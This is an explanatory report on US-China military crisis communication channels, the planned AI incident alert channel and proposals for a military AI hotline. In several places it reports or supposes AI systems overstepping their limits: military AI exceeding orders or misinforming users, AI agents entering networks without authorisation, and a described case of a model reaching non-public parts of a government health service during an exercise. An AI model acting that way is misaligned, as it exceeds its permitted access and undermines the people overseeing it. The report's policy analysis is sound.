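# Military crisis communication on AI between the United States and China, and the arms-race framing

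## Crisis communication and the existing lines between the two militaries

Military crisis communication is contact between governments or armed forces that aims to keep an incident from growing into a conflict. Examples include a telephone line between two presidents and a yearly meeting at which naval officers review the last twelve months of close passes at sea. The United States and China have set up several such arrangements since 1998. Both countries are now putting artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, which raises the question of whether they need another line for cases where a military AI system malfunctions, exceeds its orders or misinforms the people using it, and the other country feels the effects. No published agreement creates one. The question is tied to a larger dispute about whether the two countries are in an AI arms race, and whether either could win it.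 Judging the case for a new line requires knowing which lines already exist and what kinds of messages they carry.

### What contact between militaries is for

Much of crisis communication takes place before an incident, when two navies agree on how close their ships may come to each other and what the captains should say by radio. Once an incident is under way, communication helps each side explain its actions. In 1967, the US government used its hotline to Moscow to tell Soviet leaders why American ships were moving in the Mediterranean, a movement they could have taken as hostile, according to *U.S., China seek direct military communications to ‘deconflict and de-escalate’* (2025), an article in The Watch, a journal of the US military's Northern Command. Communication is also needed to end a crisis. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in April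 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days while diplomats negotiated the wording of a letter. The two governments never agreed on who was at fault, but they needed wording that would let both end the standoff.

The main danger is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what either side intended because of an accident or misreading. Suppose two aircraft collide over the South China Sea and the American commander sends destroyers to look for survivors. A Chinese commander who has only a garbled report of the collision sees warships converging and puts onshore missile crews on alert. American satellites detect the alert. Both commanders have acted sensibly on what they knew, but both are now closer to firing. A call within the first hour explaining that the destroyers were looking for survivors could stop the escalation, if the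 person at the other end believed it.

A call does much less about the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. If the United States puts anti-ship missiles on islands near Taiwan to deter an invasion, Chinese planners see that their ports are within range and add forces of their own, and the American planners who asked for the missiles feel that they were right. A call would not change this, because neither side is missing a fact that the other could supply. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy, told an event in Washington on 1 December 2026 that the United States was not out to strangle China, but that it did "insist on a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific". Chinese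 officials could believe both statements and still decide to build more ships.

Hotlines are one kind of confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its forces. The standard example is advance notice of an exercise. If the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) tells the Pentagon a week ahead that forty ships will gather for a drill, the gathering causes less alarm when it appears on radar, and the PLA gives up no ships. Arms control goes further by limiting weapons or their use, usually with some means of checking compliance. Everything the two militaries have agreed on so far about crises and encounters is confidence-building.

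### The lines, from presidents down to ships

| Level | Arrangement | Date | Who is at each end | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of state | Leaders' line | Agreed 1997, set up 1998 | The two presidents | Any subject |
| Defence ministries | Defense Telephone Link | Agreed 2007, signed 2008 | The Pentagon; China's Ministry of National Defense | Calls between senior defence officials, including notice of a crisis |
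| Defence ministries | Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Yearly in principle; 19th round December 2025 | A Pentagon deputy assistant secretary; a general from the PLA's foreign-liaison office | Defence policy in general |
| Defence ministries and staffs | Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group | First session October 2020, latest November 2026 | The Pentagon's China officials; the PLA's foreign-liaison office | How to prevent and manage crises |
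| Theatre commands | Commanders' talks | Video call September 2024, meeting August 2026 | U.S. Pacific Command; the PLA's Southern, then Eastern, Theater Command | Safe conduct, avoiding misreading |
| Fleets and air forces | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | U.S. Pacific Command with its fleet, air force and coastguard colleagues; the PLA Navy | Regular review of safety at sea and in the air |
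| Ships and aircraft | Two memoranda, with later annexes | 2014 and 2015 | The two defence ministries, as signatories | Conduct in close encounters; notice of major military activities |

Only the leaders' line and the Defense Telephone Link are hotlines, meaning direct lines kept ready between named offices. The rest are meetings and rules, and a duty officer cannot call a working group in an emergency such as a collision.

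The leaders' line has the widest reach, since two presidents can discuss anything, but news of an incident has to climb through two governments before either of them picks up. The Defense Telephone Link is closer to what most people mean by a military hotline. The two ministries agreed on it in November 2007 and signed the terms the following February, and an annex of 2015 contains a procedure for using it to notify the other side of a crisis. So a written procedure for military crisis calls has existed for eleven years. A weak point is the Chinese end. China's defence ministry does not command the PLA, which answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, and a caller therefore reaches an office that has to go and ask. (Whether anyone picks up is a separate worry. Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered in past crises.)

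The January 1998 maritime agreement commits the two sides to consult but did not create a communication line. The participants in these consultations are mostly sailors and aviators. The American delegation to the November 2025 meeting in Honolulu came from the regional command, the Pacific Fleet, Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025). In 2026 the two sides met in Hawaii at the end of May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed the year's record under the rules for encounters, discussed how to improve safety and chose topics for the 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), which was based on a PLA Navy release.

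In 2014 the US and Chinese militaries signed one memorandum on behaviour when ships and aircraft meet and another on notifying each other of major military activities, and in 2015 they added an annex on encounters in the air, according to UDN's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site. Pilots and captains who follow these rules know how to manoeuvre near the other side's craft and what to announce, which helps prevent crises without involving officials in either capital.

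Theater commanders run operations across a region, at a level between the ministries and the ships. The American commander in the Pacific is Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads U.S. Pacific Command (called U.S. Indo-Pacific Command in its own 2025 releases and still in much of the press). China divides the same waters among several commands, including the Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea, and the Eastern Theater Command, which covers the Taiwan Strait and the East China Sea.

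Paparo spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command on 9 September 2024, in what Taipei Times (2024) described as the first talks of their kind between the commanders. The call resulted from a meeting ten months earlier, in November 2023, at which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume high-level military contact, according to Smith (2024), in *Readout of Commander U.S. Indo-Pacific Command call with PLA Southern Theater Commander*. In May 2024, the defence ministers Lloyd Austin and Dong Jun discussed restarting contact between the commanders and convening a working group on crisis communications by the end of the year. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research foundation, expected "an exchange of talking points" from that meeting, Navy Times' *Austin meets with Chinese counterpart for first time since 2022* (2024) reported. Her expectation was slightly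 too pessimistic, since the commanders did hold their call.

The contact needed restoring because China had cut it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China announced that it was cancelling the theatre commanders' talks, the defence policy talks and the maritime consultations. Some press accounts, including UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* (2026), describe this as the suspension of a hotline. The difference affects what any new agreement could achieve, because a government can cancel meetings to show displeasure without weakening its own military position. China did so in the month when American and Chinese forces had most reason to talk.

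### From the Hegseth-Dong agreement to the meeting in Canada

The current round of contacts began on 31 October 2025, when Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary (the administration's title is secretary of war), met Dong on the sidelines of a meeting of Southeast Asian defence ministers in Malaysia. Hegseth said afterwards that they had agreed to set up military-to-military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise" and would meet again to settle the details, but no list of the channels followed. The maritime officers met in Honolulu in November, and the 19th round of the Defense Policy Coordination Talks took place in Washington on 15 and 16 December. There, Alvaro Smith of the Pentagon told Major General Ye Jiang that the department wanted a wider range of contacts with the PLA, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense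 Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), which gives only the American account.

Hegseth and Dong had some earlier talks to build on. The article in The Watch lists a 2024 video call, a round of policy talks and a maritime meeting in April 2025, so its judgment that direct talks had not restarted since China broke them off in 2022 is too strong. It also makes a narrower and more convincing complaint, taken from Politico, that none of those talks had produced a "reliable crisis communications link", either between the most senior officers or between the forces at sea and in the air.

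Commanders from the two sides met again after a gap of two years. Paparo and General Yang Zhibin, who leads the Eastern Theater Command, met in person for the first time on the sidelines of a conference of defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada. A photograph caption from U.S. Pacific Command (2026) dates the meeting to 31 August, though several newspapers place it in September 2026. According to U.S. Pacific Command's *Readout of Adm. Samuel J. Paparo’s Meetings on the Sidelines* (2026), they discussed safe and professional conduct between their forces and keeping lines open between senior leaders to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Yang matters more than Wu in a Taiwan crisis because Yang's command would be at the centre of it. However, a conversation at a conference gives the two sides nothing to use in the next emergency unless somebody writes down a phone number and a procedure.

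### The memorandum of September 2026

A document that might do so surfaced a few weeks later. Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and on the 26th China's Foreign Ministry published eight points that it said the two presidents had agreed on. The seventh covers a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. After the eighth point, a closing paragraph beginning "In addition" says that the two armed forces will finish a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them "as soon as possible", and will continue searching for the remains of American servicemen in China. The English text is in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

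The White House left the memorandum off its list of results. UDN reported that neither the Pentagon nor Paparo's command had publicly confirmed it by 27 September. The opening of the Associated Press story, which ran on ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), credits both governments with a statement on speeding up work on military crisis communications. Further down, the reporter attributes the memorandum to the Chinese ministry alone, which fits the other evidence better.

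The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group nonetheless met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American delegation, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation led the Chinese delegation. The Pentagon said that the delegations agreed practical measures to reduce risk were important, and that they discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly.

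The November session was the group's fourth, China's defence ministry spokesperson Chen Xi told reporters on 13 November, according to Xinhua's *国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026). The two sides held the first by video on 28 and 29 October 2020, under the slightly shorter name of Crisis Communications Working Group, according to a release carried by Defense-Aerospace. Several outlets wrongly called the November session the group's first meeting, and *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* (2026), from Portugal's Diário de Notícias, wrongly described the group as a creation of the September summit. The error probably came from the true statement that November's session was the first since Beijing announced the memorandum.

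According to the 2020 release, the delegates agreed on "the importance of establishing mechanisms for timely communication during a crisis" six years before the Washington session. Officers from the PLA's joint staff and Southern Theater Command took part, as did its foreign-liaison office. The group has met four times by the Chinese count, and the wording of what it agrees on has hardly changed.

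No signing of the memorandum had been reported by early December 2026. In mid-November the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited unnamed sources as saying that the two sides were trying to finish the text before Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that disagreement inside the American administration was slowing them down. According to the summary in Interfax's *КНР и США разрабатывают соглашение для предотвращения инцидентов между военными* (2026), the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department held different views of what the memorandum should contain. The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but does not mention the memorandum. On 3 December The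 Korea Times, carrying a report from the Hong Kong paper, still described the text as unfinished and progress as slow. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, and Washington had for months been preparing separate visits to China by Hegseth and Colby, so there were several possible occasions for signing it.

The memorandum's contents are mostly unknown. The Chinese announcement does not specify whether it would create a new hotline, set procedures for existing lines, or define which events should trigger a consultation. By mid-November the two governments had not published the procedures, each side's obligations, or the names of the officials who could activate a channel, according to Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* (2026).

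The most specific account, World Journal's *北京稱中美將簽軍事備忘錄 沒說是否建立新熱線 華府未證實* (2026), appeared in the Chinese-language press in the United States. People familiar with the talks described a system with three levels (president, minister and front-line commander), and said its most important part would be a direct connection between Paparo's command and the Eastern Theater Command. If that is right, the front-line level would be the new part, because presidents and ministers have had phone lines to each other for years. It would also be the useful part in the collision over the South China Sea imagined earlier, because the commanders moving the ships would most need to talk to each other.

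Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian account of the same Hong Kong report, describes the dispute in Washington as one over scope. It cites experts who say existing mechanisms such as the maritime agreement suit tactical incidents, like an accidental collision, but are inadequate for a large crisis over Taiwan, the Korean peninsula or nuclear weapons. Some officials probably want a narrow text about ships and aircraft while others would let it reach further, though this is an inference that none of the unnamed sources has confirmed. Denny Roy of the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, expects even a signed text to have modest effects. He thinks it would settle none of the strategic differences between the two countries, but talk between commanders could keep one side from mistaking a particular move for a hostile one. His distinction roughly matches the one between inadvertent escalation,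 which such talk could help prevent, and the security dilemma, which would remain.

Neither the Chinese sentence announcing the memorandum nor the press accounts of what the text might cover mention AI. The military talks have not covered the subject, although it has come up in related settings. The conference in Victoria took up AI-informed decision-making, according to NATO (2026), but the American account of Paparo's conversation with Yang there does not mention it. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but he was speaking of AI in general. If faulty software caused a drone to stray, its commander could presumably still use whatever line the memorandum provides, since a line for dangerous encounters does not depend on what caused them. However, no text published so far would require the commander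 to mention the software.

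## What the two governments have agreed about AI, and what is missing

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no effective military channel on AI. They have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but economic officials lead the talks on it, and neither government has published a definition of an incident or named an office that would take calls. They have also reached two understandings about keeping humans in control of weapons. The first, from 2024, is in writing and covers only nuclear weapons. The second, from November 2026, is broader but rests on what the US Treasury secretary told a television interviewer.

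### From Geneva to New York

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The governments published separate accounts instead of a joint statement, and they held no second round before Joe Biden left office.

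Biden and Xi Jinping got further on 16 November 2024, when they met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, along with a line about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear commitment for their own forces, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. China's agreement was therefore the new development.

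The Lima statement covers only the order to use a nuclear weapon, not the warning systems a president would rely on when giving it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a human then decided to fire, neither government would have violated the statement. It is still the clearest commitment on military AI that both governments have put in writing.

The next summit to touch on AI, Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, produced little on the subject. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the visit mainly as a set of trade deals, under the heading of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and concludes that they meant different things by that phrase: "Washington came away advertising deals. Beijing came away advertising a doctrine."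 A more hopeful analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. But two months later, a dialogue on AI was still only a plan, which Reuters first reported on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). Asia Times expected the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington.

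The incident channel began as an American proposal. On Sunday 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and suggested an alert system for AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted the proposal. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the exchange as candid and constructive and places it within trade consultations. UDN counts this meeting as the first session of the AI dialogue, which explains why both governments referred to the "next" one a few days later.

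### The September statements and Bessent's speech

The White House published its results from Xi's visit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own on the 26th. On AI the two documents nearly match. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange ("by" November in the American text, "in" November in the Chinese), and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. They differ on what to call the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, and described a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's English text, uses "AI" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, when asked about this, said it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry did not adopt the term. The difference is probably harmless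 if officials on both sides have the same events in mind, but nothing published shows that they do.

They also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through it, and in the same answer called for a global system of AI governance with the United Nations at its centre, Xinhua reported. But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a statement quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A simple alert line is one of the few things that fit both positions, because it sets no rules for how either country develops AI.

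The day after the visit ended, Trump told reporters that, with the United States ahead in AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about sharing technology, but the same reluctance could affect alerts too. An engineer in Beijing who learns that an American AI agent is loose on a Chinese network will want to know which model it is, what it was told to do and how to stop it. An American company or intelligence agency may prefer to keep some of those answers private. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge who follows Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

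Bessent gave the fullest official description of the plan on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The two sides expected to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to the paraphrase of the speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). In Bessent's description, the channel was still only planned, seven weeks after the two governments had agreed on it. The Chinese government's public summary did not list testing or human judgment as topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China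 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

There is no confirmation that the November session of the dialogue took place or produced any result. According to EconoTimes, in mid-November the governments had announced no date apart from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, but UDN reported that both had confirmed the 27th and that their teams had been working out the agenda and participants online and in person. Expectations were low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic aim was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks, and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no major breakthrough. Even a successful first exchange about recent incidents could have left the channel without any written procedures.

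### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026, drawing on Xinhua). The remark does not specifically mention weapons.

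Bessent described something more specific the next day on the business channel CNBC. The interview contains three versions of the agreement, all of them in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

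These versions would have different effects on actual weapons. Some warship guns fire by themselves at incoming missiles because no sailor could react in time. Such a gun is a problem if humans must be involved in *any* military decision, unless switching it on counts as involvement, but it is fine if the rule covers only major actions. If an officer orders a hundred drones into the air and their software then picks the targets, the officer has satisfied the third version by launching the operation, though most people who worry about autonomous weapons would say that the important decisions came afterwards.

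"Involved" is also a weak word, since it covers an officer who approves a list of two hundred machine-selected targets in ten minutes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

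The agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, and by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported. It seems likely that the presidents did discuss the subject, because Bessent had travelled to Shenzhen for the summit and China had accepted the nuclear version two years earlier. But the Chinese account is consistent with two quite different beliefs in Beijing: that Xi made a commitment about the PLA, or that Xi made a general remark about AI safety which the Americans then described in their own way. A Chinese general looking for instructions in the published text would find none. (Whether either country could check the other's compliance is a further difficulty.)

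The Lima statement therefore remains the firmer of the two, though it covers much less. Both are promises about who makes a decision, and either country could keep both and still have no way to tell the other that one of its systems had failed.

### What the incident channel lacks

The AI incident channel is meant to provide that way. It would need at least six things to work under pressure. The two governments have published none of them, though they may have settled something at a session on 27 November without announcing it.

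| What a working line needs | Nearest thing on record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | Bessent's phrase about incidents involving a country's own models | Whether thefts, deliberate attacks and misuse by outsiders count |
| A threshold for warning | The word "serious"; an American proposal to cover national security threats | Who judges, and how soon |
| A named office on each side | Bessent and He as heads of the talks | Who answers at three in the morning |
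| A duty on companies to report | Nothing in the September announcements | How a government would learn of an incident in time |
| Rules for a reply | Nothing | Whether the receiving side must acknowledge, investigate or hold off from acting |
| Coverage of military systems | A separate military memorandum, still unfinished, with no published mention of AI | Whether a military failure belongs on this line at all |

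Non-specialists can also see that the definition is missing. Within hours of the White House announcement, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the Shenzhen summit, Stephen Wu, who runs the investment fund Carthage Capital, was still asking whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

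Bessent's phrase about a country's own models implies that the warning comes from the country whose system went wrong. This works for a laboratory accident but works badly when somebody else is using the model. In the CNBC interview Bessent also complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. Those are presumably incidents involving China's models, but the Chinese government might know less about them than the victims do. VOA reports that Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and intentional attacks. The second kind raises a different problem, because a state that intended an attack will not announce it. For such cases the channel would have to carry questions from the victim as well as warnings from the source, and officials have described only the warnings.

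Experts who all favour a channel would set very different thresholds for using it. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that knocks out a hospital. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal company exercise, and OpenAI reported no sign that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have.

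The case for the lower threshold is stronger, at least at first. Officials who exchange a dozen routine notices a year learn who is at the other end and what a normal message looks like, practice they would not get from a line reserved for disasters. The drawback is that each notice admits a failure, and both governments may come to resent sending them.

Neither threshold matters if the government does not know what has happened. Companies own most of the systems, so Triolo argues that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large developers to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on when to tell each other. Triolo also thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. Setting this up is slow and takes more than a communiqué. The governments may also be acting in the wrong order, because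 they have announced the last step before completing the earlier ones.

It may be hardest to write down what should happen after a warning arrives. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and asked how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack, The Straits Times reported. Suppose American officials call to say that a company's agents have entered the control system of a Chinese power grid by mistake. The Chinese operators can see the intrusion but cannot tell whether it was accidental. They need to know whether the Americans will shut the agents down, how long that will take, and what evidence they will hand over. The Americans would want some assurance that China will not retaliate in the meantime. Without an agreed procedure, people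 who may never have spoken before would have to improvise all of this.

Everything officials have said since the September statements suggests that the channel is not meant for military systems, although the phrase "AI incidents" is broad enough to include them and neither statement rules them out. Bessent's agenda is about testing models before their release, and armed forces do not release their target-recognition software to the public. The Chinese list also separates the military memorandum from its point on AI. Neither government has given drone operators any reason to think that the channel is meant to carry a warning about a malfunctioning drone.

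### What follows from the Treasury's lead

There is a reasonable case for having Bessent and He handle the subject. They already run the most active talks between the two governments, and preparations for the AI dialogue have gone through the same channels, according to UDN. Over the next year or so, the most likely causes of an alert are probably intrusions by commercial software into civilian networks, about which a defence ministry has no special knowledge. China also cancelled several sets of defence talks over Taiwan in 2022, and a line run by economic officials might survive a similar dispute.

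It would be more exposed to quarrels about trade and chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent's department helped draft the latest curbs, and the trade truce runs out in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent is asking the Chinese to be frank about their AI accidents while helping to restrict the hardware they use to build AI. Keeping chips off the agenda in New York was sensible, but He's team negotiates over both AI and chips and may not keep the two separate when it is angry about one.

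The bigger problem in a military AI incident is authority. The Treasury commands no forces and would learn of a stray American drone only when the Pentagon chose to tell it. The gap is wider on the Chinese side, because Vice-Premier He belongs to the State Council, China's civilian government, which does not command the PLA. In practice, the civilian and military chains meet at Xi, who heads the party and chairs its Central Military Commission. A warning to He's office about an American aircraft with faulty software would have to go up the civilian chain to Xi and down the military one before it reached a commander who could tell a missile crew to wait. The Defense Telephone Link has a similar weakness, but the officials at its Chinese end at least deal with the PLA every day.

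The same gap could matter in an incident that begins with civilian software. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese port's computers during a standoff near Taiwan, the PLA's cyber units might well detect them before anyone in Beijing's economic ministries opened the American message. Sisson told VOA that an incident touching nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders to nuclear forces, should go quickly to the leaders of both countries. In such a case the AI channel would pass the matter to the presidents' own line, and its usefulness would depend on how many minutes that took.

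The Pentagon-PLA working group is better placed to deal with military systems, and its officials discussed adding channels at their November session. The Pentagon expects talks on defence issues to continue over the coming months, according to UDN. Neither side has said that those talks will cover AI.

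## The case for a dedicated line for military AI incidents

Most of the people who want a line for military AI incidents are scholars and former officials, and their main argument is that intent is hard to judge when a machine has no crew. When a crewed aircraft flies straight at a ship, the ship's captain can assume that the pilot chose to do it. If the aircraft has no crew, the cause could be an order, a software fault, a hacker, or a program that worked as written in a situation its designers had not foreseen. The captain cannot tell these apart by watching. The country that owns the aircraft is much more likely to find out the cause, and a call is the quickest way to share it.

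### The Sisson and Jiang papers

The most developed recent proposals come from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University. Brookings published their two papers as *Advancing human control of military AI* about two weeks before Xi's September visit to Washington. Sisson and Jiang have both taken part in a Track II dialogue, in which scholars and former officials hold talks that inform governments without binding them. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run the dialogue since October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

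The papers start from the concern that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave the other government only minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to Baptista and Chen (2026), *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and control or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and health care.

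Sisson's rule still allows a general to order an AI-enabled attack on the other side's nuclear command network. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for part of the Biden administration, proposed a stronger rule in a reply published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier product of the same dialogue. Under his proposal, both governments would pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command at all. Either military would probably find this harder to accept, because it removes an option that war planners may want to keep.

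Even the weaker rule would make a later call easier to interpret. If both governments have said that only people may start such an attack, then software that starts one alone has broken its own side's rules, and its owner has a reason to say so quickly. (A government that had ordered the attack could tell the same story.)

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the same words for different amounts of machine autonomy. Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen understanding show how much room such wording leaves for interpretation. The Track II teams ran into this sort of problem early and wrote parallel lists of terms, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese, published together in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). A common definition of human control is further off. Jiang says in *Chinese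 Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that working out what such control looks like in practice will take more research on actual military uses.

Jiang proposes a military hotline and argues for it with an example from cyber operations, in which one country's defensive AI notices suspicious activity and responds automatically. The other country reads the response as an attack and retaliates before anyone has understood what happened. With a hotline, the first government could say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

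Neither government has publicly endorsed any of this. Participants in the dialogue can claim one success, however. They agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima, as Brookings (2025) noted with some pride. It is hard to judge how much the scholars contributed. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes the Lima agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy".

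### Making crises rarer and making them less harmful

In the earlier paper, Sisson separates governance, which aims to make AI-powered military crises less likely, from preparedness, which aims to reduce the harm from those that happen anyway. Red lines and limits on who may start a cyberattack are forms of governance, while a hotline is mostly a form of preparedness. The hotline therefore has to be worth having even if every red line fails.

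Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The initiation, which sets off the crisis, may be a technical failure or a government's use of the system to disrupt or destroy something, whether on purpose, by accident or without authority. Technical failures include errors that engineers can identify, errors they cannot, and signals distorted by something in nature. The action is what the machine then does, the effect is the damage, and the response is what the harmed country does about it.

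The harmed country can see the action and its effect, but it has to guess at the initiation when choosing a response. A hotline call could supply that missing information. It would not change the initiation, action or effect, but it could help keep the response from turning a collision into a battle.

Preparing for a crisis also requires less agreement in advance than restricting AI systems does. Sisson points out that nobody has an accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is, which leaves governments with little basis for deciding which systems to restrict first. They can set up a phone line without making that decision.

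The line would work better between people who already know each other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit research group, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before that crisis comes. Some of the groundwork is informal. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe trips to Shanghai and Beijing to test frameworks, build relationships and look for common ground, which they consider the foundation that serious dialogue needs. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Christian Ruhl argued against waiting for the AI equivalent.

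Kahl suggests that in quiet periods the two militaries could tell each other about exercises with drone swarms and afterwards share what they had learned about safety. They could also agree on ways to check that a voice or text on the line is genuine, and promise not to fake each other's messages with AI. The last suggestion deserves more attention than it gets, because a convincing imitation of an admiral's voice could make the hotline itself a cause of a crisis.

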